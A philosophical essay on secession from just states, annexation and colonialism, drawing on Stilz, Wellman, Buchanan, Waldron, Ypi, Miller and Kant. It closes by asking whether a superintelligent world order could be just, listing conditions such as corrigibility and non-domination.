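In a footnote to *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, Wellman (2021) says that two of Stilz's premises seem to support more secession than she is willing to allow. Stilz holds that Denmark may stay independent of Sweden even if the two countries' laws and values are indistinguishable, because a shared political will normally includes a commitment to govern together with particular people. She also holds that people may refuse to be coerced by an alien state unless basic justice for other people depends on it.

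This objection is strong in the coast's case. If the coast can run fair courts and the order can keep everyone else safe, nobody's basic justice depends on the order ruling the coast. And if the Danes can refuse to join Sweden without first proving years of alienation, it is not obvious why the coast should have to prove it before leaving the order.

Stilz once argued that existing schemes of cooperation deserve special protection because people make plans around existing borders. Miller grants that such expectations count for something, but notes that citizens of colonial empires also expected to keep their colonies.

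Stilz has a better answer, which concerns the 600,000 people who voted to stay. If the coast leaves, they get a new ruler, whereas nobody does when the Danes refuse a merger. They may see the new state as an alien power, and basic justice doesn't require them to live under it, because the existing order was already protecting everyone's rights. Both camps therefore have a complaint under Stilz's principle, which is a good reason to look for a federal arrangement. Wellman's objection is strongest where almost nobody wants to stay, but Stilz often accepts secession in those cases anyway.

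Buchanan, who bases a duty of justice on human rights, allows no claim-right to secede unilaterally from a just state. He argues partly that governments have a reason to be just if just states are immune to secession. He also worries about the human rights violations that contested secessions often bring, and about peaceful relations between states.

But none of this shows that leaving a just state is wrong in itself, and Buchanan doesn't treat it that way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a constitution should not include a right to secede, because minorities would use the threat of leaving as a veto. Buchanan replies that a constitution can make secession difficult enough to prevent this. Ethiopia's, for instance, requires two supermajorities and a waiting period. If people had a natural duty not to leave just states, it would be odd for a just constitution to provide a procedure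 for leaving.

The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that Buchanan and Wellman are each right about some cases. Croatia's secession from Yugoslavia set off a war with mass killings, and anyone who knew the region's history could have expected violence. Where secession is that dangerous, a group should have to show serious injustice. Where there is little risk, as the entry says of Norway in 1905, that requirement is too demanding. The entry adds that Wellman treats risk arbitrarily if he holds that a group has no right to secede when one of the two states would fail, but has a right that is merely overridden when the likely result is a regional war.

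This compromise is hard to reconcile with the argument against leaving. If secession is wrong because it withholds support from a just state, it should be wrong in peaceful cases too.

### Norway leaves Sweden

By 1905, Norway and Sweden had shared a king for 91 years. Norway had its own parliament, but the foreign ministry in Stockholm handled foreign affairs for both countries, and many Norwegians thought it neglected their interests. On 7 June the Norwegian parliament declared the union dissolved. In a referendum on 13 August, in which only men could vote, 368,208 voters approved the dissolution and 184 opposed it, with a turnout of about 85%. People feared war for some months, but the two governments negotiated, and by late October Sweden had recognised Norway as independent.

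The Norwegians do not seem to have breached any duty of justice. The union wasn't committing the kinds of injustice on Buchanan's list, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it would have been unreasonable for Sweden to demand proof of serious injustice before letting them go. The entry counts this as secession by agreement, but Sweden agreed only after the Norwegian declaration. If the Norwegians had a duty to support the union until Sweden released them, they were failing in it all summer. That is possible, but it is an odd thing to hold against them, since both peoples had working governments throughout.

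Norway was an easier case than the coast, though. A Norwegian farmer with a boundary dispute could go to a Norwegian court before and after the separation, so nobody had to build a new legal system. Almost no voters wanted to keep the union. Two kingdoms with one king were also a much looser association than a single state, and someone could reasonably deny that premise A ever tied Norwegians to the union as it ties people to their own courts. The case supports the view that a nearly unanimous people with its own institutions may leave peacefully, but it gives no comparable support to a 70% majority that wants to take the other 30% along.

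Miller uses Norway against Stilz, who in 2015 explained the alienation of Scots and Quebeckers partly by their distinctive political priorities. He doubts that Norwegians and Swedes had significantly different political values when they separated, and he cites surveys in which Scottish values differ very little from those in much of England. This counts against Stilz's explanation but not clearly against her conditions, because two peoples can have the same values and each still want to govern itself, as she says of Denmark and Sweden. But the less she relies on different values, the closer she comes to Wellman, who thinks a group's wish to govern itself separately is enough if it is capable of doing so.

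The case also shows how hard it is to apply a rule about catastrophe in advance. Norway's departure looks safe now because no war followed, but in July 1905 a cautious newspaper reader might have told the Norwegians to wait.

### The coast and its minority

Suppose the coast has an elected regional council with a good record and has held three referendums over twelve years, all with high turnout and about 70% voting to leave. This would be decent evidence that it meets Stilz's conditions, though the order could still argue that the coast's people are just impatient rather than alienated.

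On Wellman's theory, the coast could become independent. Stilz would probably favour extensive autonomy, because 30% is a large minority. The coast might run its own schools, police and local courts, while the order kept some responsibilities and its courts heard certain appeals. Buchanan would deny the coast a claim-right to secede as long as the order was just. But he has considered adding to his list of injustices a state's refusal to negotiate over autonomy with a group that has a reasonable claim to it. If he is right to add it, the order could keep its immunity only by negotiating.

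So the order could not settle the matter by appealing to the coast's duty of justice. If the coast would replace one just government with another without a gap, premise D is false on Wellman's view. On Stilz's view it is doubtful, since the coast may no longer owe its support to this government in particular. In her theory, the main obstacle to full independence is what the coast owes the people who want to stay.

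Autonomy is worth little, however, if the order can revoke it at will. Stilz wants other states to penalise a government that refuses autonomy to a minority with a good claim, but a world order has no other states outside it to do this. People on the coast might therefore reasonably ask for a guarantee of autonomy that the order could not revoke alone.

What the coast owes its minority depends partly on where they live. Suppose 150,000 people live in a port at the edge of the region and 135,000 of them want to stay in the order. They affirm their present government, so by Stilz's test the order still has a good claim to rule the port. The coast should leave without the port if both sides can manage that way. Without the port, support for independence in the region would rise from 70% to about 75%, but 465,000 people there would still want to stay in the order.

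If the people who want to stay live street by street among those who want to leave, no border can separate them. The first group would have to live under an independent coast's courts, just as the socialists have to live under a capitalist state's. Stilz says that a group claiming self-determination should give such minorities special representation, or make accommodations on issues they feel strongly about. The Stanford Encyclopedia also raises the possibility of dual citizenship, and of compensation for people who lose out under the new state's property law. Under premise B, the minority were content in a just state, so it seems the coast should offer them at least these measures.

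The coast's departure would not make these residents fail in their own duty of justice, since they supported the order's courts while those courts governed them and can support the coast's courts afterwards. Their complaint is that they have lost a government they thought of as their own. The people of the coast cannot easily dismiss this complaint, because they want to leave in order to have a government they could think of as their own.

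### The scattered households

The 40,000 households may be more alienated than anyone on the coast, but they don't meet Stilz's second condition, and Wellman's theory doesn't support their case either. They are like a driver who insists on following different traffic rules from everyone else on the road, rather than one who changes insurers.

At two and a half people per household, they number 100,000, about as many as live in Tonga. If they moved to one thinly populated district, elected a council and governed well for some years, they might come to meet the conditions they now fail. They could not push out the people already living there, because on Stilz's account anyone who lives somewhere without having wrongly taken the place has a right to remain. They also could not leave those residents out of the council.

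Many of the households would probably rather keep their homes. Those who stay could ask the order for accommodations like those the coast would owe its own minority, such as a stronger voice in decisions they feel strongly about. The order might also let them settle disputes among themselves by their own rules, as long as neighbours outside the group could still take them to the order's courts.

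## Would the duty bind people to a just foreign ruler?

People can come under a new government without leaving the old one. Suppose a just state sends officials into a country that did not invite them, takes over the courts and the tax office, and runs both well. If everyone must support the just institutions that apply to them, the inhabitants seem to owe the foreign state taxes and obedience. Waldron's 1993 account supports the same conclusion, since it holds that an organisation that is just, effective and without rivals can have a claim even on people who never wanted it.

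Most people would say that a foreign ruler needs more than justice to bind people. If they are right, premise A is too simple, and whatever the just foreign ruler lacks might also be missing when a region wants to leave a just state.

### The annexation objection

The problem is most direct for functionalist theories, which base the right to rule on doing justice. In *Territorial Jurisdiction*, Taylor calls it an "ideal takeover" when one state takes control of another's territory without violence or threats, respects everyone's rights and then governs justly. Critics say functionalists can't explain why the usurper would not gain a full right to rule there.

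Taylor discusses two examples. In Stilz's example, the Allies have rightly occupied Germany in 1945, and the United States then turns its zone into another American state, protects the Germans' rights and gives them the vote. In Simmons's example, the United States pushes its southern border barriers a few miles into Mexico, makes everyone in the strip a citizen and governs them fairly, while Mexico can only protest. It is not enough to answer that the annexer should never have come, because that is true only in the Mexican case.

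The objection also applies to colonies. Stilz recalls reformers who campaigned against lynching and forced labour in the colonies without wanting to end colonial rule. One French critic of forced labour, writing in 1934, accepted "the general and abstract justice of colonization" and wanted only to purify it. If protecting people's rights is all a ruler has to do, the colonial power would have wronged nobody once such reformers had succeeded completely.

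A functionalist could accept this and point out that no real empire came close to being just. But the principle has been useful to real empires. Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), quotes the nineteenth-century liberal John Stuart Mill, who thought that foreign conquest was likely to benefit "barbarous" nations. A functionalist can reject Mill's contempt for these peoples more easily than his inference, because if a state's right to rule comes from doing justice, a people that governs itself badly has no right to rule that a better ruler could violate.

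### Kant on acquiring states

European monarchs used to leave countries to one another in their wills. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant denied that one independent state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. He argued that a state is a society of persons, and that only that society may dispose of itself. He compared a state to a tree with its own roots, and argued that grafting it onto another state ends its existence as a "moral personality" and makes it a commodity. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he also denied that the victor in a war may turn the defeated state into a colony, even one that keeps its own constitution and makes its own internal laws.

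This explains why a king may not sell a country. It is less clear why a state may not annex another country and make all its people citizens, since that would not treat them as goods. Miller asks what the "moral personality" is that annexation would end, and he thinks Kant had nations in mind. It can't be the citizens' joint authorship of their laws, because Kant did not require a legitimate state to be democratic. In his lectures on anthropology, Kant also denied that a people's character depends entirely on its form of government, so he seems to have believed that peoples have characters of their own.

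Another reading doesn't rely on the idea of nations. Kant lets people force their neighbours into a state because there is otherwise no law between them, but the citizens of an existing state already have law. Ypi suggests that this is why he allowed people to compel individuals, but not organised political groups, to unite. Once a group's own system guarantees certain rights, outsiders may have to respect some of its claims. On this reading, a state that annexed Canada could not claim to be rescuing Canadians from the state of nature, though a state that annexed Germany in 1945 could have claimed something like that.

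Kant's ban also applies only to the annexing state. He tells subjects to obey the existing power whatever its origin, so he seems to think that the annexer does wrong and that its new subjects must still obey it. These views are consistent, though they let a wrongdoer gain a claim to obedience by doing wrong.

### "Not in a respectful way"

In *Two Conceptions of Self-Determination* (2010), Waldron defends the right of each territory's people to work out their own constitution and laws without outside interference, a right that his earlier paper on natural duties lacked. In a passage that Miller quotes, he says that an empire could settle their disputes for them, "but not in a respectful way", because the people involved may have their own perspective on how to solve them.

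Miller finds this mysterious, because people who merely live near one another need not share any perspective, and after independence a local majority may impose its will on a minority just as the empire did. The first objection seems unfair to Waldron. Ines and Karl disagree about the stream, but each could still resent an outsider who settled the matter without listening to either of them.

But if that is the disrespect, an empire can remove it by letting its subjects vote. Stilz tests this by imagining that, after the Libyan uprising of 2011, France overthrows Muammar Gaddafi, annexes Libya, governs it justly and gives the Libyans the same democratic rights as everyone else in a republic of about 72 million people. France could even hold a referendum on the union first. The Libyans would be about one in twelve of the population, so the French could approve the union without their support.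 Although every Libyan would have a say, the annexation still seems wrong because the Libyans would have no say separate from the French.

Real empires sometimes came close to this. France gave all adult Algerians the vote in the 1950s, and Ireland elected 105 of the 707 members of the British parliament in 1918. Miller points out that the Irish grievance can't have been that they were outvoted in parliament, since every region of England was in a minority there too.

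Waldron has to assume that Libyans or the Irish live in a separate territory to explain why they should have a separate say. He gives Portuguese rule over Mozambique as an example of what his principle forbids, but Miller asks why Mozambique was not simply a distant district of Portugal. The sea between them can't settle the question, because Tenerife is also separated by sea from mainland Spain and is still part of Spain.

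Perhaps the disrespect lies in the colonisers' attitude. Weltman reports that Agrawal and Buchanan think the fundamental wrong of colonialism is that colonisers regard the colonised as similar to children. He objects that some obviously wrongful colonial rule doesn't involve this attitude. The imagined takeovers support his objection, since American officials could annex Canada while thinking Canadians perfectly capable of governing themselves.

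### No usurpers

Stilz first tried to meet the objection with an extra condition. In *Nations, states, and territory* (2011), she held that a state has a right to its territory if:

- it effectively implements a system of law that regulates property there;
- its subjects have a legitimate claim to live there;
- it rules in the people's name, by protecting basic rights and providing for political participation;
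- it is not a usurper.

If the United States annexed Canada and governed it well, the United States would meet the first three conditions. Canadians would still live where they had a right to live, under effective law and with a vote. So only the ban on usurpers rules out the annexation, and that ban needs a justification.

Ypi doubts that a theory that bases the right to rule on justice can explain why it would be wrong for a just foreign ruler to take over a country. Taking a country is usurpation only if somebody else was entitled to rule it. If justice creates that entitlement, people under an unjust government have no protection against a civilising conqueror. If something else creates it, justice is not the whole basis of the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* gives the example of Morocco, which presumably did not respect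 human rights when France colonised it. On a theory based on justice, France therefore violated no territorial right of Morocco's.

Stilz can also appeal to what a people has built together. In an earlier article that Miller quotes, she says that Canadians have worked together over time to build institutions that reflect their own "principles and priorities", and that a forced merger would disrespect what they have done. She extends this to failed governments in the introduction to her 2011 article, reproduced in the blog post *Nations* (2014). When a state collapses, becomes illegitimate or falls to a usurper, she says, its people keep a residual claim to set up a legitimate state on their territory. By "the people" she means the collective subject of the earlier state, whatever its culture, so the Germans of 1945 would have this claim.

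The account works well for Canada and fairly well for Germany. But as Miller says, it favours groups that have had a state of their own. Before the Europeans came, some colonised regions had only loosely organised local communities, or were ruled by another distant empire. On this account, their inhabitants would have a weaker claim to independence than Canadians, although colonial rule there looks at least as wrong.

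### Equal terms

Ypi tries to explain the wrong of colonialism without relying on nations or rights to territory. In her view, colonialism is wrong because it creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. An association can deny them these terms in how it begins or in the rules it follows afterwards. A just foreign ruler follows just rules, so the wrong must lie in how the association began.

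In her example, two women, Susan and Lina, have a duty to agree on terms for living together, but Lina refuses to talk. Lina may be wrong to refuse, but it would be wrong for Susan to assault her to make her negotiate, because the resulting terms would not be as much Lina's as Susan's. Similarly, a people might be wrong to reject a fair offer of union, but forcing it on them would still be wrong.

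Consent also has to be genuine. In the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, Maori chiefs gave Queen Victoria "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Maori text, they gave up government over their land but kept the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship", which Ypi thinks is very close to sovereignty.

Since most existing states also began with force, Ypi has to explain why they are not all illegitimate. She compares colonial rule to a forced marriage, and citizenship to growing up in a family, where children don't choose their parents but later take over running the household. The family comparison seems to fit many states, but it would also fit the annexed Libyans' children, who would grow up with the same vote as anyone in Paris. So it doesn't show why Libya should be independent in the next generation.

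*The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) summarises Valentini's objection that Ypi is unclear about whom the colonisers treat unequally. If they wrong each colonised person as an individual, it is hard to see what is still wrong once everybody has an equal vote. If they wrong a group that can act as one, then people who had no such group before the colonisers arrived seem to have no complaint. Ypi says she assumes that we know which groups count as political collectives, and she includes tribal societies. That assumption is reasonable for the Maori chiefs, who negotiated a treaty, but it leaves open, as Waldron's account did, which people form a group with a claim of its own.

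### Miller's dilemma

Miller thinks neo-Kantians, as he calls Waldron and Stilz, can't answer that question and remain Kantians. Kant explains why people need a state but not where its borders should be. Once force and accident have set the borders, "the people" are whoever lives inside them. A benign empire also gives everyone inside its borders a working legal system. To condemn it, neo-Kantians have to require something more of a ruler, and Miller argues that anything they could add would depart from Kant.

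They could demand more distributive justice, so that a ruler loses its claim over a group that it treats unfairly. But Kantians think people need a state partly because they disagree about what is fair, and a state could not settle those disagreements if every group that felt unfairly treated were free to leave with its land. Buchanan avoids this problem by counting only grave wrongs, such as persistent violations of human rights, but Miller doubts that Irish republicans could have shown any in 1916, when the worst British policies were decades in the past. And no standard of distribution, however high, can rule out just colonial rule, because a colonial power might distribute wealth more fairly than a local government would.

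Neo-Kantians could instead appeal to national identity, which is Miller's own solution. He thinks the Irish had a claim to govern themselves because they widely shared an Irish identity, which having seats in the British parliament did not change. He adds that Kant was willing to let ordinary motives serve moral ends, as when he expected love of trade to promote peace, so his followers could let national feeling help hold states together.

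Waldron and Stilz reject this appeal to nationality partly because nations tend to distinguish full members from marginal ones, as in the phrase "true Brit". Nationality also fails to explain why some takeovers are wrong. Two just states might have people who speak one language, share a history and think of themselves as one nation, but prefer two governments. If one state forcibly absorbed the other, the people it absorbed would have the same complaint as the Canadians. Miller could reply that people who insist on separate states are not really one nation. But then their wish to be separate explains the wrong, rather than their language or history.

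The remaining possibility is to let people choose their rulers, or at least to require that the people affirm them. Miller agrees that this explains why colonised peoples could resist even a benign empire. But he objects that it leads to voluntarism, the same objection he makes to Stilz's later theory.

### Does a shared will escape the dilemma?

Taylor tries to explain what makes such a takeover wrong without adding anything to justice. He argues that the natural duty leaves people some choice about how to promote justice. A voter may support a party that wants everyone to have enough, even if a more egalitarian party would serve justice better. A gifted activist may spend her evenings gardening. Nobody may force either of them to do more for justice. Similarly, the citizens of a decent but imperfect state may refuse a takeover that would make their country more just. But people may not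 use this freedom to violate basic rights or to stop institutions from coordinating people, so individuals can't each decide which state to pay taxes to.

This is a good reply because it starts from the duty that caused the problem. But a country has to accept or refuse a takeover as a whole. If three in four Canadians refuse, Taylor must explain why their refusal also counts for the fourth, and why only Canadians vote, rather than all North Americans. He needs a group that can decide together, so he still faces Miller's question.

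Stilz's later theory describes such a group. She argues in her 2019 book, which Taylor quotes, that a state must reflect its people's shared will about "how (and by whom) they should be ruled". She draws on the philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory of joint action, in which people act jointly when each does her part because they are doing something together, and they all know this about one another. Citizens who affirm their state maintain it jointly in this sense. An annexer could copy every law in Canada without taking over this joint activity, because the Canadians would not be doing it with the annexer. Citizens' support for their state counts only if they are safe, have enough to live on and can speak freely, since otherwise they might be acting out of fear.

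A shared will does not have to be national. Stilz mentions Belgium and India, whose citizens she thinks cooperate willingly without sharing a national culture, though Miller disputes such examples. So she avoids nationalism, but she still gives people a choice of ruler. Her best defence for letting a people veto a takeover while denying that a region may leave would be that the Canadians impose no new government on anyone by refusing annexation, whereas the coast would impose one on its minority by seceding.

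The German example makes this position hard to hold. In 1945 the Germans had no just government to keep, and the occupation began justly and, by assumption, continued justly. If they could still demand independence because they experienced American rule as alien, it seems that a region of a just state could demand it for the same reason. Taylor concludes that anyone who condemns the annexation of Germany must accept some right to secede from just states. He is prepared to accept such a right for groups that are willing and able to run a sufficiently just state.

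One could answer that an occupier takes power only for a limited task, just as someone who runs a shop while its owner is in hospital has to give it back, however well she runs it. But this comparison assumes that Germany still belonged to the Germans as a people. That is Stilz's residual claim again, and it would leave groups that never had a state without protection. Taylor's conclusion therefore seems right, at least for regions where nearly everybody wants to leave. Regions like the coast, where a large minority wants to stay, are harder cases.

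Defenders of the argument against leaving can say that justice is enough to bind people, but then a just conqueror acquires subjects by conquering them. They can avoid this by saying that people must also accept their ruler, but then a region that persistently rejects its just state has at least some claim to leave.

### Does time cure conquest?

France conquered Normandy in the thirteenth century, and hardly anyone thinks it has to give Normandy back. So a regime founded by force can apparently come to bind people born under it, though it is less obvious how.

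The passage of time alone can't remove the reason to restore a people's independence. Stilz compares Ireland with Hawaii. Ireland still wanted independence in 1920, centuries after Britain conquered it. In Hawaii, a group of American plantation owners overthrew the monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. A nationalist movement demanded the monarchy's return in the early 1900s, but over time the planters lost their power and discrimination against Hawaiians gradually eased. When Hawaii held a referendum on becoming an American state, 93% voted in favour. Stilz concludes that any reason to restore independence had lapsed. The vote is limited evidence for this, because a vote on statehood does not show how many people would have preferred independence, but it does suggest that many Hawaiians had come to accept American rule.

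Simmons thinks rights to land do not fade in this way, because people can inherit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that rights protect people's interests, and that a right may lapse when the interest it protects no longer exists. That is plausible for a claim to govern Normandy on behalf of people who are now content to be French.

Functionalists have a special difficulty here, because a conqueror can start to govern justly within days. Simmons objects that, on their view, last week's wrongs no longer count today. Taylor replies that doing justice includes righting one's own past wrongs. In the border case, the United States would owe Mexico the strip of land. Until it returned the strip, other states could rightly put some kinds of pressure on it, so it would not yet have a full right to rule there. It might eventually gain that right, perhaps long after everyone involved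 had died.

But why should it gain the right then, if it never returned the land? Ypi has a better explanation. She thinks the injustice ends when the association's rules genuinely follow the wronged group's will and the way the association began no longer disadvantages that group. On this view, time helps only because it gives people the chance to accept their government freely. A patient conqueror could exploit this by governing well until there is a generation that has known nothing else. That is an unpleasant result, but if the grandchildren sincerely want to keep their government, taking it away would repeat the original wrong.

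Some people born under the conqueror will still reject it. Suppose a woman grows up in an annexed Toronto and wants Canada back. She still owes it to her neighbours to accept the courts' verdicts and pay towards the hospitals, as she would under any just government. But it doesn't follow that she must help keep the annexer in power, or that the annexer may stay when most of Canada asks it to leave. Waldron's 1993 account does not clearly separate these duties, because the same facts about who is in control determine both whom people must obey and whom they must recognise as their government.

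### What has to be added to justice

People therefore seem to have a duty to comply, for the time being, with a human ruler who is just and in effective control, even a foreign one. They have a duty to keep that ruler only if most of the people also accept the government as theirs, in conditions where they could safely reject it. "The people" here must mean a group with a territory and some institutions through which it can decide, because one household's refusal can't close the courts that its neighbours depend on. Nothing in these cases shows that the group must also be a nation.

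Stilz makes an exception for cases where the foreigners' departure would let one part of the population oppress another. Stilz thinks their rule can then be provisionally legitimate without the people's acceptance. The foreigners should prepare the country for independence as quickly as possible, and an impartial international body should decide when it is ready, because a colonial power can't be trusted to judge its own subjects. The League of Nations tried something similar after 1919 with a commission to supervise the powers that ruled its mandated territories, but many of the commissioners were former colonial administrators.

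## Can a superintelligent order be just in the sense the argument needs?

Premise B, that the order is just, has so far been an assumption. It may be unsafe even if engineers try to build a superintelligence to be just, because people can mean at least three things when they call a government "just by design", and a machine could meet one of these standards and fail the others.

### Outcomes, procedures and authority

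Suppose the order divides the cod off the coast among 500 boats. When its designers call it just, they may mean that the outcome is just, because each boat gets a fair quota. They may mean that the procedure is fair, because the order publishes its rules in advance, treats similar boats alike and hears skippers who dispute their quotas. Or they may mean that the order rules in the name of the people it governs, who authorised it to divide the fish and can withdraw that authority. A machine that worked out perfectly fair quotas by a secret method would reach a just outcome by an unfair procedure. Even if it published its method and heard every complaint, it might still have seized the fishery without the people's authorisation.

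Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, draws nearly the same distinction by asking what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. He is writing about the computer systems that companies and governments use today, not about a world government. But he thinks that good results never settle whether power is used in the right way or by the right people, and that people with a wise and benign dictator still have good reason to overthrow him.

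Different versions of the natural duty require different standards of justice. Wellman's duty of rescue requires little more than a just outcome, since its purpose is to keep people safe. Buchanan's duty to secure human rights also requires fair procedures, if a fair trial is one of those rights. Rawls asks for more. As Waldron notes, he treats the just distribution of political power as a separate topic, because people who disagree in good faith may have to put up with policies they think unjust. Kant and Stilz require a government to rule in its people's name, and Stilz adds that the people must accept the government as theirs. So premise B could be true on Wellman's version and false on Stilz's, and a defender of the order can't combine Wellman's easy standard of justice with Kant's strict duty.

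### Kant on fathers and rulers

Kant's standard is among the hardest for a machine to meet. In *Theory and Practice* he argues that public law must come from the will of the whole people, because a person can be wronged by someone else's decision for him but not by his own. He concludes that "an individual will cannot legislate for a commonwealth". By this standard, a machine can't bind Karl merely by calculating who should have the meadow, any more than Ines can bind him merely by fencing it.

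Kant also rejects paternalism, even when it is benevolent (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). A ruler who cares for the people as a father cares for his children decides how they ought to be happy, and they can only hope that he means well. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism". People disagree about what happiness is, and he thinks they may each pursue it in their own way if they leave others free to do the same. His objection is therefore not only that such a ruler might make mistakes. A machine that correctly predicted that the shipowner would be happier as a teacher, and closed her shipyard so that she would become one, would be a despot in this sense.

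This objection concerns a ruler's aims, so it doesn't count against every machine. A superintelligent order could run courts, protect property and leave people to look for happiness themselves. Kant even lets a government promote prosperity where the state needs it to stay strong and stable, for instance by restricting imports. That permission would apply less often to a world order than to a state, because a world order would have no foreign enemies to prepare for.

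An order that avoids paternalism could still be despotic. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* notes that Kant also uses the word for law and force without freedom. The order would still have to separate making laws from executing them. It might give those jobs to different machines, but if one machine could rewrite the other, they probably wouldn't count as separate powers.

### Could a machine hold a public office?

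The best case for a machine ruler starts from Kant's having few requirements for who may rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separates who rules from how they rule and does not stress self-government. The Kant Lexicon adds that a people's authority can lie with a monarch who rules on their behalf. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant says the head of state may be a person in the physical or the moral sense, and mentions the ruling council of Venice. A council has no body or feelings of its own, so a sovereign doesn't have to be a single human being.

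Kant also does not require that anyone actually agreed to be ruled. He treats the original contract as an idea for testing laws, and denies that it ever took place. A law passes the test if a whole people could agree to it, even if they would probably refuse today. A law that creates a hereditary ruling class fails, as does a war tax that exempts some landowners and not others. A war tax that falls proportionately on everyone passes, even if taxpayers think the war unnecessary, because the war might be unavoidable. A machine would have no relatives to favour, and could apply this test at least as carefully as an eighteenth-century king.

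One might object that only a person can hold an office, since an official has to grasp what justice requires and act on it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could be a person. In Rawls's later political theory, a person is anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires the ability to feel. They don't think current systems have these capacities, but they think designers may soon be able to build systems that do.

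Being a person would only make the machine a fellow member of society, though, and on Kant's view no member may legislate for the rest on its own authority. If the machine is only a tool, somebody else rules through it. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests that a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. If a few engineers could change the order's decisions whenever they liked, the engineers would be ruling the coast.

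Like the judge who rules on Karl's stream, the machine would need a public office. Kant's account of her authority doesn't seem to require that she be human. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, reports that AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's. He expects such work to challenge theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. Kant's theory is less exposed to this challenge than it might seem, because on his view a law's legitimacy depends on whose will it represents, and a human parliament can adopt a bill that a machine wrote.

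It is harder to see how the machine could *be* the parliament. The political theorist Robert S. Taylor argues that a republic in Kant's sense needs a representative democratic legislature. In his view, Kant supported enlightened monarchs as part of a transition to self-government that the monarchs themselves would begin. If so, a machine could perhaps make the laws while it prepared to hand the job to elected representatives. Varden, who thinks Kant's minimum doesn't include democracy, could allow the machine to make the laws for longer.

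Even then it could not make its own rule permanent. Kant holds that a legislator may not impose on a people what the people could not impose on itself. His example is a law that fixes a church's doctrines for ever, which would stop later generations from correcting old mistakes. By the same reasoning, an order whose basic rules nobody could ever change would be unjust, even if everyone alive had voted for it. (Kant would still allow people only to criticise it, not to resist.)

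Kant defends the freedom to criticise partly because rulers make mistakes. He says that to assume a ruler never errs is to imply that the ruler is "more than a human being". This reason is hard to apply to a superintelligence, which would be more than a human being in the relevant respect. But Kant also says that each person needs to be convinced by reason that the coercion he lives under is lawful. Even a ruler who never made a mistake would have to convince people that its coercion was lawful.

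### Does a ruler who knows the answer need a vote?

Waldron remarks that most people think a just institution must be democratic, and his reason is that institutions distribute political power as well as money. He had human institutions in mind, so it is an open question whether there would be anything left to vote on if a superintelligence knew what justice required.

Justice leaves many questions open, such as which of two equally fair tax systems to adopt. A superintelligence couldn't settle such a question by knowing more, because both systems are equally just. It could toss a coin, but the people who will live with the result seem to have a better claim to choose.

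Cases with a right answer are more difficult. Suppose that the just inheritance tax is 40%, the order knows this, and 60% of voters want 20%. If voting is only a way for people to find the answer, the order should ignore them, as a teacher would ignore a class vote on the answer to a sum. But Waldron treats voting as part of the just distribution of power, and being right about the stream doesn't give Karl any power over Ines. So the order takes away the voters' share of power even when it improves the tax. The voters shouldn't always win, since poorer people may suffer from their mistake, and a majority has no claim to enslave anyone. But if most people are right about democracy, an order that never holds a vote is not fully just, and Waldron defends a duty only to fully just institutions.

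According to Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A marine biologist may know exactly how many cod are left, but that doesn't entitle her to fine fishing boats. Estlund's point is a good answer to anyone who says that people must obey the order because it is wise. It is a weaker answer to Waldron, who never bases the duty on a ruler's wisdom. Without the requirement of democracy, his tests of justice, effectiveness and legitimacy would give him little reason to exclude a machine.

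Expertise may also justify authority over only some of what a government does. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, notes that most theorists think no state has authority over all its subjects on every issue. Consent, expertise and the need for coordination support some laws but leave "authority gaps" elsewhere. He suggests that democratic states may have fewer gaps. The shipowner might have a duty to follow the order's rules on hull strength but no duty to pay for its opera houses.

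An order could also combine voting with machine rule, as Bostrom allows, if elected representatives set its aims and the machine carried them out. Such an order might meet Waldron's standard. But only one in every 4,000 of the world's people would live on the coast, so they would have equal votes but no separate say, like Libyans under a democratic France.

### What people would want if they knew more

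A designer might reply that the order doesn't need ballots, because it can work out people's extrapolated volition. But this volition would be a kind of hypothetical consent, which Waldron uses only to pick out one institution from its rivals, not to create the duty to support it.

Extrapolated volition is badly suited even to that job, which requires almost everyone to know what most people would choose. If a machine calculates that wiser versions of the coast's people would want to stay, the actual people can't use that result to decide whom to support. Waldron's surgeon could guess at consent because her patient was unconscious, but the coast's people can say what they want, and 1.4 million of them have voted to leave.

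Waldron may once have given hypothetical consent a larger role. Estlund reports that an earlier essay by Waldron suggests sympathy with a liberalism based on such consent, meaning acceptance by everyone who meets some minimal moral criteria. But these criteria require much less than the extra knowledge and reflection that a superintelligence would add, and many people on the coast presumably meet them already. If these people have reasonable objections to the order, it fails this test too.

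The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kant's test of possible agreement is whether a law distributes rights and burdens in a way that everyone could rationally accept, not whether people would vote for it given their actual preferences. The test limits what a ruler may do. Extrapolated volition instead guides the ruler in deciding what to do *for* people, as a father decides for his children. Perhaps people who knew more would want above all to run their own lives, and then the order would let them, but their freedom would still depend on its calculation of what they would want.

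We also can't discount the coast's refusal by assuming it is wrongful, because the argument against leaving was supposed to prove that refusing is wrong.

### Rulers whose reasoning nobody can follow

Rost directly examines government by a superintelligence, but in a much weaker form than the order. His superintelligence does one limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and have to renew it regularly. He excludes world government, so applying his results to the order is an extrapolation. But his conditions would presumably be harder for a world government to meet.

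There are six conditions:

- **Legitimacy:** people can assess and accept the reasons for its decisions.
- **Accountability:** somebody can demand answers from it and impose penalties.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** it has no uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives, whether or not it would use that power.
- **Subsidiarity:** it does only what lower levels of government can't do.
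- **Resilience:** if it fails, the rest of government can carry on.

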